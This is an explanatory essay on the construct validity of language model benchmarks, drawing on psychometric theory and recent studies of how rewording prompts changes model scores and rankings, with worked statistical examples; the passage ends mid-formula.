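# Construct validity of language model benchmarks and what robustness to rephrased prompts shows

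## What a benchmark score is meant to show

A language model benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and researchers run many models on the same tasks and publish the scores, often as a ranked table, under the name of a capability such as reasoning or harmlessness. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a model's answers, so some benchmark authors reword their prompts, run the models again and check whether the models rank in the same order. If they do, does that show that the benchmark measures the capability it is named for?

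If models rank in the same order after prompts are reworded, the ranking is consistent, but it could reflect reasoning ability or some other trait that the models keep across wordings. Psychologists have argued for most of a century over what test scores mean, because nobody can directly observe much of what they test for, such as anxiety or intelligence. They call such a trait a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct.

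### From arithmetic problems to "reasoning"

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of several hundred benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon", its term for the construct. Its worked example is GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match, which is whether the model's final answer agrees with the answer key.

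*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems written by people, with about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps, mostly basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces one in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to give the total, 72. A GSM8K score is the percentage of the model's answers that match the key.

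Cobbe and colleagues present the dataset as a way to probe "informal reasoning ability". The score is only the percentage of final answers that match the answer key, and their paper contains several reasons for caution in treating it as a measure of that ability. One is that the key can be wrong. In one of their three sample problems, six people at a party share 36 cans of soda. Three people drink three cans each, two drink four each and one drinks five, which makes 22 cans and leaves 14. The printed solution mistakenly adds another 3 to the total drunk and gives 11, so exact match would mark the correct answer wrong. Such cases are probably rare, since the team estimated that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contain errors serious enough to break them.

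The opposite error also occurs, when flawed reasoning produces the right answer. To train a second model, a "verifier", to recognise correct solutions, the team labelled example solutions by the final answer alone. They noted that this marks some solutions as correct despite their flawed reasoning. Any metric that checks only the final answer can make the same error.

Scores on GSM8K also depend on skills other than reasoning. The models of 2021 often miscalculated, so the team gave them a calculator. Without it, a low score might have reflected poor multiplication. Scores also varied with how a model was trained to answer. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6 percent of the problems after training to write out its steps, and 5.2 percent after training to give the answer directly. Neither figure is obviously the model's "reasoning ability". Later researchers wrote new problems in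 the style of GSM8K and found that scores dropped significantly. Bean and colleagues read this as a likely sign of contamination, meaning that the training data probably included the test problems or close variants of them.

They consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade school maths questions, but ask for greater clarity when results are interpreted as evidence of logical reasoning. This is a broader claim based on the same items and scores.

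### Construct validity and a rival account

The term "construct validity" comes from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what testers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), developed the idea fully in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Construct validation is necessary when testers accept neither an outcome nor a body of items as an adequate definition of the quality they want to measure. An employer doesn't need it if a block test is used only to predict some other outcome, and whether workers can manipulate blocks doesn't matter. Nor does a tester who defines a body of material and samples from it systematically, because the sampling is then the evidence that the test is valid.

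The evidence needed to validate GSM8K depends on what it is claimed to test. If the claim is about grade school word problems, the benchmark needs to be a fair sample of them. That approach doesn't work for a claim about reasoning in general, because there is no agreed set of reasoning problems to sample from. There is also no outside outcome that everyone would accept as the standard for reasoning.

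Cronbach and Meehl illustrated construct validation with an imagined test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Using the test only to predict sweating requires no further argument, but claiming that it measures proneness to anxiety does, because it might instead measure academic ambition. In their example, scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of a student's tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, while their correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible. The negligible correlations make ambition an unlikely explanation. The claim therefore rests on a web of predicted relations, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, and at least some of those relations must involve things that people can observe. When a prediction fails, the test, the theory of the construct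 or the experiment may be wrong.

"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) argues that validation should estimate how much of the variation in test scores the construct accounts for, rather than simply declare the test valid. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 percent (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the same test correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then 36 percent is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share. The construct would therefore account for between 36 and 84 percent of the variation, which is a wide range but more informative than a verdict of "valid".

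They held that highly stable scores can count for or against an interpretation, depending on the theory of the construct. For example, a questionnaire about passing moods would be suspect if it gave each person the same score every week.

Cronbach and Meehl also remarked that one validates a principle for making inferences from a test, not the test itself. Messick built a general theory around this point in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He held that validity is a property of what the scores mean and of the actions people take because of them, not of the test. He described two threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for lasting reasons unrelated to the construct, such as a habit of guessing.

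GSM8K is a thin sample of reasoning in general, because its problems require nothing beyond early algebra. Its scores are also open to irrelevant variance, which can push them in either direction. Messick's examples were a test of subject knowledge with undue reading demands, which is unfairly hard for poor readers, and a reading test with a passage some pupils already know, which is unfairly easy for them. A model that has memorised test problems has a similar advantage to those pupils. Reading skill is harder to classify, since Cobbe and colleagues wrote that the main difficulty of their problems lies in both interpreting the question and reasoning through the steps. It is part of the construct if the claim is about solving word problems, but a source of irrelevant variance if the claim is about reasoning alone.

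The main rival to this view treats validity as a property of the test itself. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They objected that validity theory had come to concentrate on knowledge, meaning and correlation rather than on what exists and what causes what. Messick called validity an evolving property because evidence about scores keeps accumulating, but on the causal account new evidence changes what people know about a test, not whether it is valid.

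The causal account sets a demanding standard for benchmarks. It is far from clear that "reasoning" or "harmlessness" names a single attribute that a language model has more or less of. If no such attribute exists, no benchmark can measure it, however consistent its scores are. The evidential account is easier to work with and prevails in educational testing, and Bean and colleagues adopt a version of it. But the causal account requires a score to change when the capability changes, and correlations among existing models can easily fail to show whether it does.

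### Kane's chain of inferences

If validity belongs to an interpretation, an investigator needs a way to break the interpretation into parts. The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed a framework for this that educators now use widely. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to the framework, describes four inferences that lead from an observed performance to a decision. The first, scoring, turns the observation into a score. The second, generalisation, is that the score reflects performance across the test setting, including items and conditions the test did not use. The third, extrapolation, is that the score reflects performance in the real world, which for a benchmark means the capability in its title, wherever a model might use it. The last, which Kane called implications, applies the score to a decision.

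| Inference | The claim, for a GSM8K score | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Comparing final answers with the key separates good solutions from bad ones | A wrong key, or a right answer from flawed reasoning |
| Generalisation | The model would do about as well on other problems of this type and with other wordings | Too few items, or sensitivity to phrasing |
| Extrapolation | The score reflects mathematical reasoning beyond the test | Memorised problems, or too narrow a range of items |
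| Use in a decision | The score is a sound basis for choosing or releasing a model | A job that depends mostly on other abilities |

Each link needs its own evidence, and a more ambitious claim needs more of it. Someone who wants to know only how a model will do on next year's grade school problems can stop at generalisation. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for educators, sorts common types of evidence by the inference they support, with sampling strategy, internal consistency and agreement between raters under generalisation, and the authenticity of the test's context under extrapolation. Rewording a prompt is a check on generalisation, since it repeats the measurement with a change that should make no difference. A benchmark can have excellent evidence for generalisation and still have none for extrapolation.

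### Reliability and rank correlation

Reliability is how consistent scores are when someone repeats a measurement, changing only things that should not affect the result. Prompt robustness is one kind of reliability. It is how little a score or ranking changes when the wording of a prompt changes but the request does not. Researchers who care mainly about which model is better tend to report ranking stability, the agreement between two rankings of the same models, usually expressed as a rank correlation.

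In an invented example, models A to E score 92, 88, 85, 79 and 70 percent on the original prompts and 86, 80, 83, 71 and 66 percent on reworded prompts. The only change in the ranking is that B and C swap places.

Spearman's coefficient is based on how far each model moves. With *d* for the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* for the number of models, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). B and C have each moved one place, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the coefficient is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Kendall's coefficient is based on pairs. Five models form ten pairs, of which nine keep their order and one reverses, so the coefficient is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Both coefficients run from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones, but Spearman's gives more weight to large moves because it squares the differences. If model A had dropped from first place to last while the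 other four kept their order, Spearman's coefficient would be 0 and Kendall's 0.2.

These coefficients depend only on the order of the models, so neither reflects that every model in the example did worse on the reworded prompts, by 5.6 points on average. A high coefficient is also easy to get by chance when there are few models. Five models can finish in 120 different orders, and five of those orders give a Spearman coefficient of at least 0.9 with the original, so a random shuffle would reach 0.9 about once in 24 tries.

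### The evidence that benchmark authors offer

The review by Bean and colleagues, from November 2025, is the broadest attempt to find out how often benchmark authors argue for what their scores mean. They started from 46,114 papers at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, covering three from 2018 to 2024 and the other three from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and a language model screened those down to 522. Human reviewers then settled on 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine experts coded the papers for construct, task, metric and claims.

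Of the 445 papers, 53.4 percent presented some evidence that their benchmark was valid. The reviewers counted generously, and even an author's suggestion that the design better captured users' intentions could qualify. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so most of the rankings did not indicate which differences might be noise. Most papers (78.2 percent) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, meaning that the same term has several competing definitions or no clear one. The reviewers give harmlessness as an example. Exact match was by far the most common metric, and 81.3 percent of benchmarks used it at least in part.

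The counts in the review's appendix show that only 23 benchmarks had their results compared with results from more realistic use. The review's text reports that 31.2 percent of papers included a comparison with a more realistic setting, but the counts behind that figure include 119 benchmarks that the reviewers coded as realistic in themselves. In Kane's terms, direct evidence for extrapolation was very scarce.

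These percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Pairs of reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their mean agreement over 30 questions was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lower on the questions that matter most here: 0.317 on whether a definition is contested, 0.305 on whether the authors assessed the validity of their own benchmark, and 0.073, barely above chance, on the yes-or-no question of whether a paper explicitly defines its construct. It seems safe to conclude that roughly half of these papers include an argument for validity and that few include statistical tests of their comparisons, but a difference of several points between two categories with low agreement means little. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released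 without peer review.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist of 28 items under eight headings. Under the heading on building a representative dataset, they advise including tasks that probe known sensitivities of language models, such as permuted or varied inputs, and in discussing GSM8K they suggest rewording the questions. They expect this to make results more robust. Under a separate heading on justifying construct validity, they instead ask for, among other things, a rationale that connects the task and metric to the definition of the construct, and a comparison with existing evaluations of similar constructs.

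## How much rephrasing a prompt changes scores and rankings

A tester can vary at least four parts of a multiple-choice prompt without changing the meaning of the question. The first is the instruction template, which is the same text around every question, such as a request to pick the best answer. The second is the wording of each question. The third is the answer format, which covers how the options are labelled and what form the reply should take. The fourth is the order of the options, which usually has no meaning.

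Studies of "prompt sensitivity" often vary only one or two of these. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used 12 templates with different instructions and answer formats but left the questions unchanged. One template labels the options [A] to [D] and asks the model to respond with "Option" and a letter, while another numbers them 1 to 4 and ends with "Response:". *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) reworded the questions but kept the template and the order of the options fixed. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which reordering the options changed performance. Its own tests add typos, stray spaces and quotation marks, so they measure tolerance for noise more than for rewording.

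A claim that a benchmark is robust can also mean different things: that a model gives the same answer to each item, that it keeps the same average score, or that a group of models stays in the same order. In the invented cases below, models A, B and C answer 100 questions before and after the prompt is changed.

| What changes | Scores before | Scores after | Same answers? | Same averages? | Same order? |
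|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model gets 10 questions newly right and 10 newly wrong | 80, 70, 60 | 80, 70, 60 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Each model loses 8 questions | 80, 70, 60 | 72, 62, 52 | No | No | Yes |
| A loses one question and B gains one | 80, 79, 78 | 79, 80, 78 | Nearly | Nearly | No |
| A gives the same answers, but the scoring rule fails to recognise 30 of them | 80, 70, 60 | 50, 70, 60 | Yes | No | No |

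When models are nearly tied, changing two answers out of 300 can lower Spearman's coefficient to 0.5. The last case in the table is possible because a score depends on the scoring rule as well as the answers.

### Early warnings

The first large studies found that scores depended heavily on the prompt. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied formatting details such as capital letters, spaces and separators. According to Romanou and colleagues, the study showed that even these minor changes could affect performance significantly. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) paraphrased the prompts for 39 tasks and tested 20 models on them, evaluating more than 6.5 million instances. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which surveys this work, reports that the choice of paraphrase changed both the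 models' scores and their rankings. It also cites an extreme case from Cao and colleagues (2024), in which the open-weight model Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best.

Polo and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, took this variation as given and tried to estimate the full distribution of a model's accuracy across prompts. Of two papers from September 2025, one found that rankings stayed stable even though answers changed, and the other traced much of the instability to how researchers scored the answers.

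### Rewording the questions

Lunardi and colleagues took 52,966 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, which cover school science, reading comprehension, common sense and the 57 academic subjects of a benchmark called MMLU. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of nearly every question. The team gave the originals and the paraphrases to 34 models, almost all open-weight. Each model had to reply with a number from 1 to 4, and the team took its most probable token as the answer, which rules out differences due to random sampling.

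Across six wordings of each question, models gave the same answer every time to an average of 70 to 85 percent of questions, depending on the benchmark. They gave three different answers to only 1.6 to 4.8 percent of questions, and chose all four options on less than 1 percent. Consistency fell with each paraphrase the team added, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from studies that used 12 or 24 versions of each prompt.

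The team compared each model's score on the original questions with its scores on 1,000 random mixtures of the wordings. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored above the middle half of their mixture scores on the original wording, one scored below it, and five fell within it. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. These counts don't measure the size of the effect. Each mixture averages over many questions, so the range is narrow and a small loss is enough to put a model outside it. The original scores in the paper average about 0.585 over all models and benchmarks, against 0.54 for both the first and the last paraphrase. That suggests a loss of four or five points, if the two figures cover comparable questions.

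The rankings barely changed. On all six benchmarks, Kendall's coefficient between the ranking on the original questions and the ranking by median score on the mixtures was above 0.9. But the models chosen differed so widely in accuracy that their order was easy to preserve. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy ranged from 0.22, slightly below random guessing, to 0.94, so losing a few points would seldom move a model below many others.

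The coefficient is also of little help in choosing between the leading models. Thirty-four models form 561 pairs, so a coefficient of 0.9 allows about 28 reversed pairs. The top five models on ARC-Challenge scored between 0.92 and 0.94. If those five had reversed their order and no other model had moved, ten pairs would have reversed and the coefficient would still have been 0.96.

Some of the weakest models were among the most consistent. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, accuracy and consistency had a correlation of −0.51, while among larger models the correlation was 0.79. In the paper's table of scores, six models, including bloom-560m and falcon-7b-instruct, scored within a point of one another on every benchmark, always between 22 and 27 percent. The most likely explanation is that each model chose the same option number for nearly every question, which would make its answers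 consistent across rewordings but no more accurate than chance.

The team left manual checks of the paraphrases to future work, so it is less clear how much of the lost accuracy comes from the models' sensitivity to wording. Their evidence that the paraphrases preserved meaning was indirect, such as the equal average accuracy on the first and last paraphrases. But the averages would also be equal if every paraphrase had the same chance of distorting its question. The team also suggests that models may have memorised the original wording of older benchmarks, which would explain why more models did better on the originals there. However, with only six benchmarks, the correlation with release date (−0.33) was not significant.

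### Changing the template and the scoring rule

Hua and colleagues suspected that the usual scoring methods exaggerated prompt sensitivity. They ran four small open-weight models and three proprietary ones on six benchmarks, and scored five of the six both conventionally and with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional method was log-likelihood scoring, which counts the option a model assigns the highest probability as its answer. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, it was word overlap with the reference answer, which gives "Fifty years" only half marks if the reference is "50 years". The judge model received the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the reference.

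The scoring method made a large difference. With conventional scoring, the accuracy of Google's open-weight Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper's text also gives a range of 0.17 with the judge, which cannot be right, since 12 scores that span 0.17 have a standard deviation of at least 0.035.) The models' ranking was also more stable with the judge. The table gives the mean Spearman coefficient over all pairs of templates.

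| Benchmark | Conventional scoring, four open models | Judge model, same four models | Judge model, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On NarrativeQA, where only four models could handle the long stories, the coefficient rose to 0.87, from 0.59 according to the paper's table or 0.40 according to its text. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, it was 0.96 with both methods. The conventional scoring rule for MATH already accepts equivalent expressions, so this result supports the view that crude scoring rules cause much of the instability elsewhere.

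The fairest comparison is between the two columns for the same four models. The coefficients for all seven are higher partly because the proprietary models are stronger, at least on ARC-Challenge, where each of them beat all four open models. If three models always finish above four others, the expected Spearman coefficient is 0.75 when the order within each group is random. If the order of the lower four has a mean coefficient of 0.50, as on GPQA Diamond, the same separation raises the overall coefficient to at least 0.84. Most of the rise from 0.50 to 0.90 on that benchmark could therefore come from adding stronger models, without the order of the original four being any more stable.

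On the multiple-choice benchmarks, log-likelihood scoring uses the probabilities of the options, while the judge scores a written reply. Switching to the judge therefore changes the model's task as well as the scoring method, and some of the improvement may come from letting the model answer in full. The age of the models does not seem to explain the improvement, because the standard deviation for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat also fell with the judge, from 0.14 to 0.02.

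The judge's scores could have been stable because it missed errors, so the team compared its verdicts with people's. For each of the six benchmarks, they collected one model's answers to 50 sampled questions under all 12 templates, for a total of 600 answers. Three students marked every answer against the reference. Chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) between the students' majority verdict and the judge was at least 0.97 on four benchmarks. It was 0.86 on MATH and 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the students also agreed least among themselves. This is good evidence that the judge marked accurately when it had a reference answer. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, produced similar rankings on ARC-Challenge. However, *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording a judge's instructions can reorder models on some tasks.

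When the students marked the answers, 88 percent of questions on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, got the same verdict under all 12 templates. The share was 86 percent on ARC-Challenge, 68 percent on MATH and only 52 percent on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. This fairly describes the average scores, but not the individual answers on GPQA Diamond, where the verdict on nearly half the questions changed with the template.

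### Robustness and accuracy

GPQA Diamond is the hardest of the three multiple-choice benchmarks in that study. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (February 2026) argue that robustness depends mainly on difficulty. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, ranging from film review sentiment to GPQA. They ran every example in 24 configurations, which combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise and two temperature settings. A model counted as robust on an example only if its output was the same in all 24.

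Accuracy explained 92.4 percent of the variance in robustness across models and datasets. On the film reviews, where the models scored between 95 and 97 percent, they were robust on 81 to 94 percent of examples. The team found the models far more consistent than a random baseline, in which a model has the same probability *p* of success in each of the 24 configurations, independently each time. Such a model would be right in all 24 with probability *p*²⁴, which is 0.48 for *p* = 0.97 and less than 0.005 for *p* = 0.8.

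However, consistency can easily exceed this baseline, which is calculated as if all questions were equally hard. A model that always solves the same 80 questions and always gives the same wrong answers to the other 20 is consistent on all 100, even though its accuracy is 0.8. Part of the relationship between consistency and accuracy also arises because a question usually has one right answer and several wrong ones, so a more accurate model has fewer chances to be inconsistent.

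There are exceptions. Two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, scored within a point of each other on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but the larger was robust on 78 percent of examples and the smaller on 56 percent. The team also reanalysed results from ToRR, a table-reasoning benchmark that measures robustness by how little the score on each example varies. On its questions about financial tables, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score of 14 models, 0.04, and the highest robustness, 0.63, because it almost always failed, as did the weak models in Lunardi and colleagues' study.

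The results from Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that a model's answers will be fairly stable on tasks where its score is close to perfect, but unstable on the harder tasks that developers mostly use to compare new models. This supports only part of their argument that researchers could give robustness less attention because it is likely to improve as models master a task. Because the study used only two wordings per dataset, it is better evidence about small disturbances in general than about paraphrasing.

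### Newer models and agents

*Brittlebench* (revised October 2026) tests two frontier models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight models. For each type of change, Romanou and colleagues took the version that lowered scores most and averaged the drop over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The worst paraphrase lowered scores by only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and at most 1.2 for the open-weight models, but by 5.7 for GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning. Typos and other changes to individual words lowered every model's score by 6.5 to 9.4 points. Padding the prompt with extra characters lowered scores by anywhere from 0.8 points for GPT-5 to 21.6 for Llama 3.1 8B.

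The team suggests that the paraphrases did little harm because GPT-4o wrote them, and a model may rephrase questions in more standard language that makes them easier to answer. But Lunardi and colleagues also used machine-written paraphrases and found that most models lost accuracy, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

A single change to the prompt altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases. This figure counts any change in order, so it can be consistent with the coefficients above 0.9 in Lunardi and colleagues' study. If two neighbours among six models swap places, Spearman's coefficient is still 0.94. Without worked examples in the prompt, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation left most of the order intact, with an average coefficient between 0.87 and 0.91. Padding the prompt with quotation marks or new lines changed the order more, with an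 average coefficient between 0.63 and 0.67.

Romanou and colleagues also separated the effect of prompts from the difficulty of questions. Let *Y* be 1 when an answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong. The variance of *Y* over all questions and versions of the prompt then splits into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = *V*(item) + *V*(prompt)

*V*(item) is the variance between questions in how often the model gets them right. *V*(prompt) is the variance in correctness between versions of the same question, averaged over questions. Suppose a model answers one of two questions correctly in every version and the other in half of its versions. Its overall accuracy is 0.75 and the total variance is 0.1875. The variance is 0 within the first question and 0.25 within the second, so *V*(prompt) is 0.125, or two thirds of the total.

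By this measure, prompts accounted for roughly half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because the team ran each prompt only once and so could not separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. The share can also be large even when scores change little. If nearly all the questions are easy for a model, there is little variance between questions, so even a few changed answers account for much of the total variance.

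Rewording has more chances to cause errors when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, and on simulated customer service. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. Prompt robustness was the accuracy on the paraphrases divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. It varied substantially between models and was generally modestly better in the latest ones. Most models were much more robust to simulated tool failures and changed data formats than to paraphrases.

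On GAIA, robustness had no systematic relationship with task difficulty. This seems to conflict with the findings of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. The GAIA measure was a ratio of average accuracies, which stays at 1 if an agent solves the same number of tasks after rewording, even if they are different tasks. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues required the same output every time.

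Paraphrases also need to be checked for changes to the task. One of Rabanser and colleagues' printed examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One paraphrase mentions France and asks directly about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. Other robustness tests change the task on purpose. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) alters users' requests partly by leaving out information or adding contradictions, so a failure on those requests is not evidence of sensitivity to wording.

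*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports more careful screening of paraphrases. Its benchmark asks models to choose what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrased all 285 prompts, and the researchers dropped every paraphrase that either of two judges rejected, which left 262. They also read 50 of the paraphrases themselves and found no changes of meaning. Four models showed no statistically reliable shift in their choices.

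Researchers can test equivalence more directly for software. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, kept the request the same and rewrote the code that an agent had to repair, for example by renaming variables or swapping the branches of a condition. They checked their rewriting rules on three projects with about 43,000 tests, and every test gave the same result after the rewriting. They then gave 54 repair tasks to four models, each in two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools). The rewriting lowered success rates by up to 6.7 points, and the drop was significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B was among the most robust models in one scaffold and the most fragile in the other. Robustness in these tests therefore depended on the scaffold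 as well as the model.

### Scoring over several prompts

Many of these researchers recommend multi-prompt evaluation, running each model with several versions of the prompt and reporting more than a single score. Cao and colleagues argue for reporting the worst result rather than the more obvious average, as a lower limit on what users can expect. Polo and colleagues' estimated distribution would provide both the average and the worst result. Some purposes don't require many prompts. On ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave nearly the same ranking stability and variation in scores as more than 100.

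*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) measures how far models depart from Earth animals when they invent an alien creature. A paraphrase test showed that scores depended on wording, so the benchmark averages scores over six prompts. The six are not paraphrases of one another. One specifies a planet without light, another specifies a planet with ten times Earth's gravity, and a third asks for a creature as different from any on Earth as possible. The average therefore covers a wider range of tasks than paraphrases would, and differences between the prompts mix the effect of wording with the effect of the task. Four different models ranked first on at least one of the six prompts.

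An average over prompts also keeps any error the prompts share. Over Hua and colleagues' templates, Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 0.37 with conventional scoring and 0.56 with the judge. Reporting only the conventional average would have hidden the large swings between templates and still given a score 0.19 below the judge's.

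## What stable rankings can and cannot establish

Suppose the authors of a reasoning benchmark reword its prompts and find that 30 models finish in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. They conclude that the benchmark measures reasoning. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The rewordings leave the capability that the questions demand unchanged.
2. Wording was a serious rival explanation of the original ranking.
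3. Whatever stays constant across the wordings is reasoning.

Researchers can support the premises about wording by checking their paraphrases and by including models with scores close enough that wording could change their order. But no number of paraphrases can show that what stays constant across them is reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats construct validity and prompt sensitivity as separate limits on what a score can support.

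### Testing the premises

Paraphrases sometimes change the task. In Rabanser and colleagues' study of AI agents, one paraphrase named the country that the agent was supposed to work out. If models change rank after a rewording like that, the benchmark may still be sound, because the two versions are different tasks. Replacing only a word or two reduces this risk, but it is a weak test because few people would expect such a small change to reorder the models. More thorough rewriting is a stronger test, but it is more likely to make a question easier or harder.

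A ranking that stays stable when prompts are rephrased often rules out only an explanation that was already implausible, namely that wording caused the differences between models. The models in Lunardi and colleagues' study differ so widely in accuracy that wording was unlikely to account for most of the gaps. Wording is a plausible explanation only for models a point or two apart, so it would be more informative to report how often each pair of neighbours keeps its order.

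Any one kind of rewording tests only some of the ways that wording can affect a model's score. If a model has memorised the exact text of the questions, paraphrasing them should lower its score. If it learned the answers from web pages that discuss the same problems in other words, it may keep its advantage. If it does well because it has learned a particular answer template, rewording the questions inside that template will make no difference.

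The remaining premise, that the constant part is reasoning, matters most for validity. Rewording leaves the questions, answer key and scoring rule unchanged, so any lasting property of a model that affects its performance on those questions under that rule can affect its score under every wording. Such a property is a nuisance trait if it is not the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. Examples are an answering style that suits the scoring rule and always choosing the same option number, as some of the weakest models in Lunardi and colleagues' study probably did.

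*Classical Test Theory*, a textbook chapter, defines a test taker's "true score" as the average score over imagined repetitions of the measurement. Despite its name, the true score is a property of the measurement procedure, and scores can be highly consistent on a test that measures the wrong attribute. Truong and Koyejo, in *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook updated in June 2026, define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between test takers. When the test takers are language models, differences in lasting habits count towards that share just as much as differences in reasoning. Truong and Koyejo also hold that the data alone cannot establish validity, because substantively different causes can produce the same pattern of answers.

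Stable rankings under rewording support only one of Kane's inferences, generalisation, and only across wordings. To show that rankings also generalise to other questions, researchers would have to test models on other questions.

### A stable score that mostly measures something else

A simple model shows how far stability and validity can come apart. Suppose that each language model's score has three parts:

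score = capability + nuisance trait + prompt error

A model's capability and nuisance trait stay the same across prompts, while the prompt error varies independently from one prompt to the next. Suppose also that the three parts are uncorrelated and account for 20%, 70% and 10% of the variance in scores.

Scores on two different prompts share the capability and the nuisance trait, which account for 0.2 and 0.7 of the variance, so they correlate at 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. The correlation between the score and the capability is their covariance, 0.2, divided by the product of their standard deviations, 1 and √0.2, which gives √0.2, or about 0.45. The ranking would look very stable across prompts even though capability accounts for only a fifth of the variance in scores.

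Averaging over ten prompts divides the variance of the prompt error by ten, from 0.1 to 0.01, which lowers the total variance to 0.91. The correlation between two such averages, each over its own ten prompts, is 0.90/0.91, or 0.99. The correlation with the capability rises only to √(0.2/0.91), or 0.47, and more prompts would barely raise it further, because prompt error was only a small part of the variance unrelated to the capability.

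Other divisions of the constant part produce the same stability:

| Capability share | Nuisance share | Correlation between two prompts | Correlation with capability, one prompt | Correlation with capability, average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is the best possible case, and its value of 0.95 is a general ceiling. Let *C* be the capability and *T* the constant part of the score, whatever it consists of. Prompt error is unrelated to *C*, so the covariance of the score with *C* equals the covariance of *T* with *C*. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

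corr(score, *C*) = corr(*T*, *C*) × √reliability

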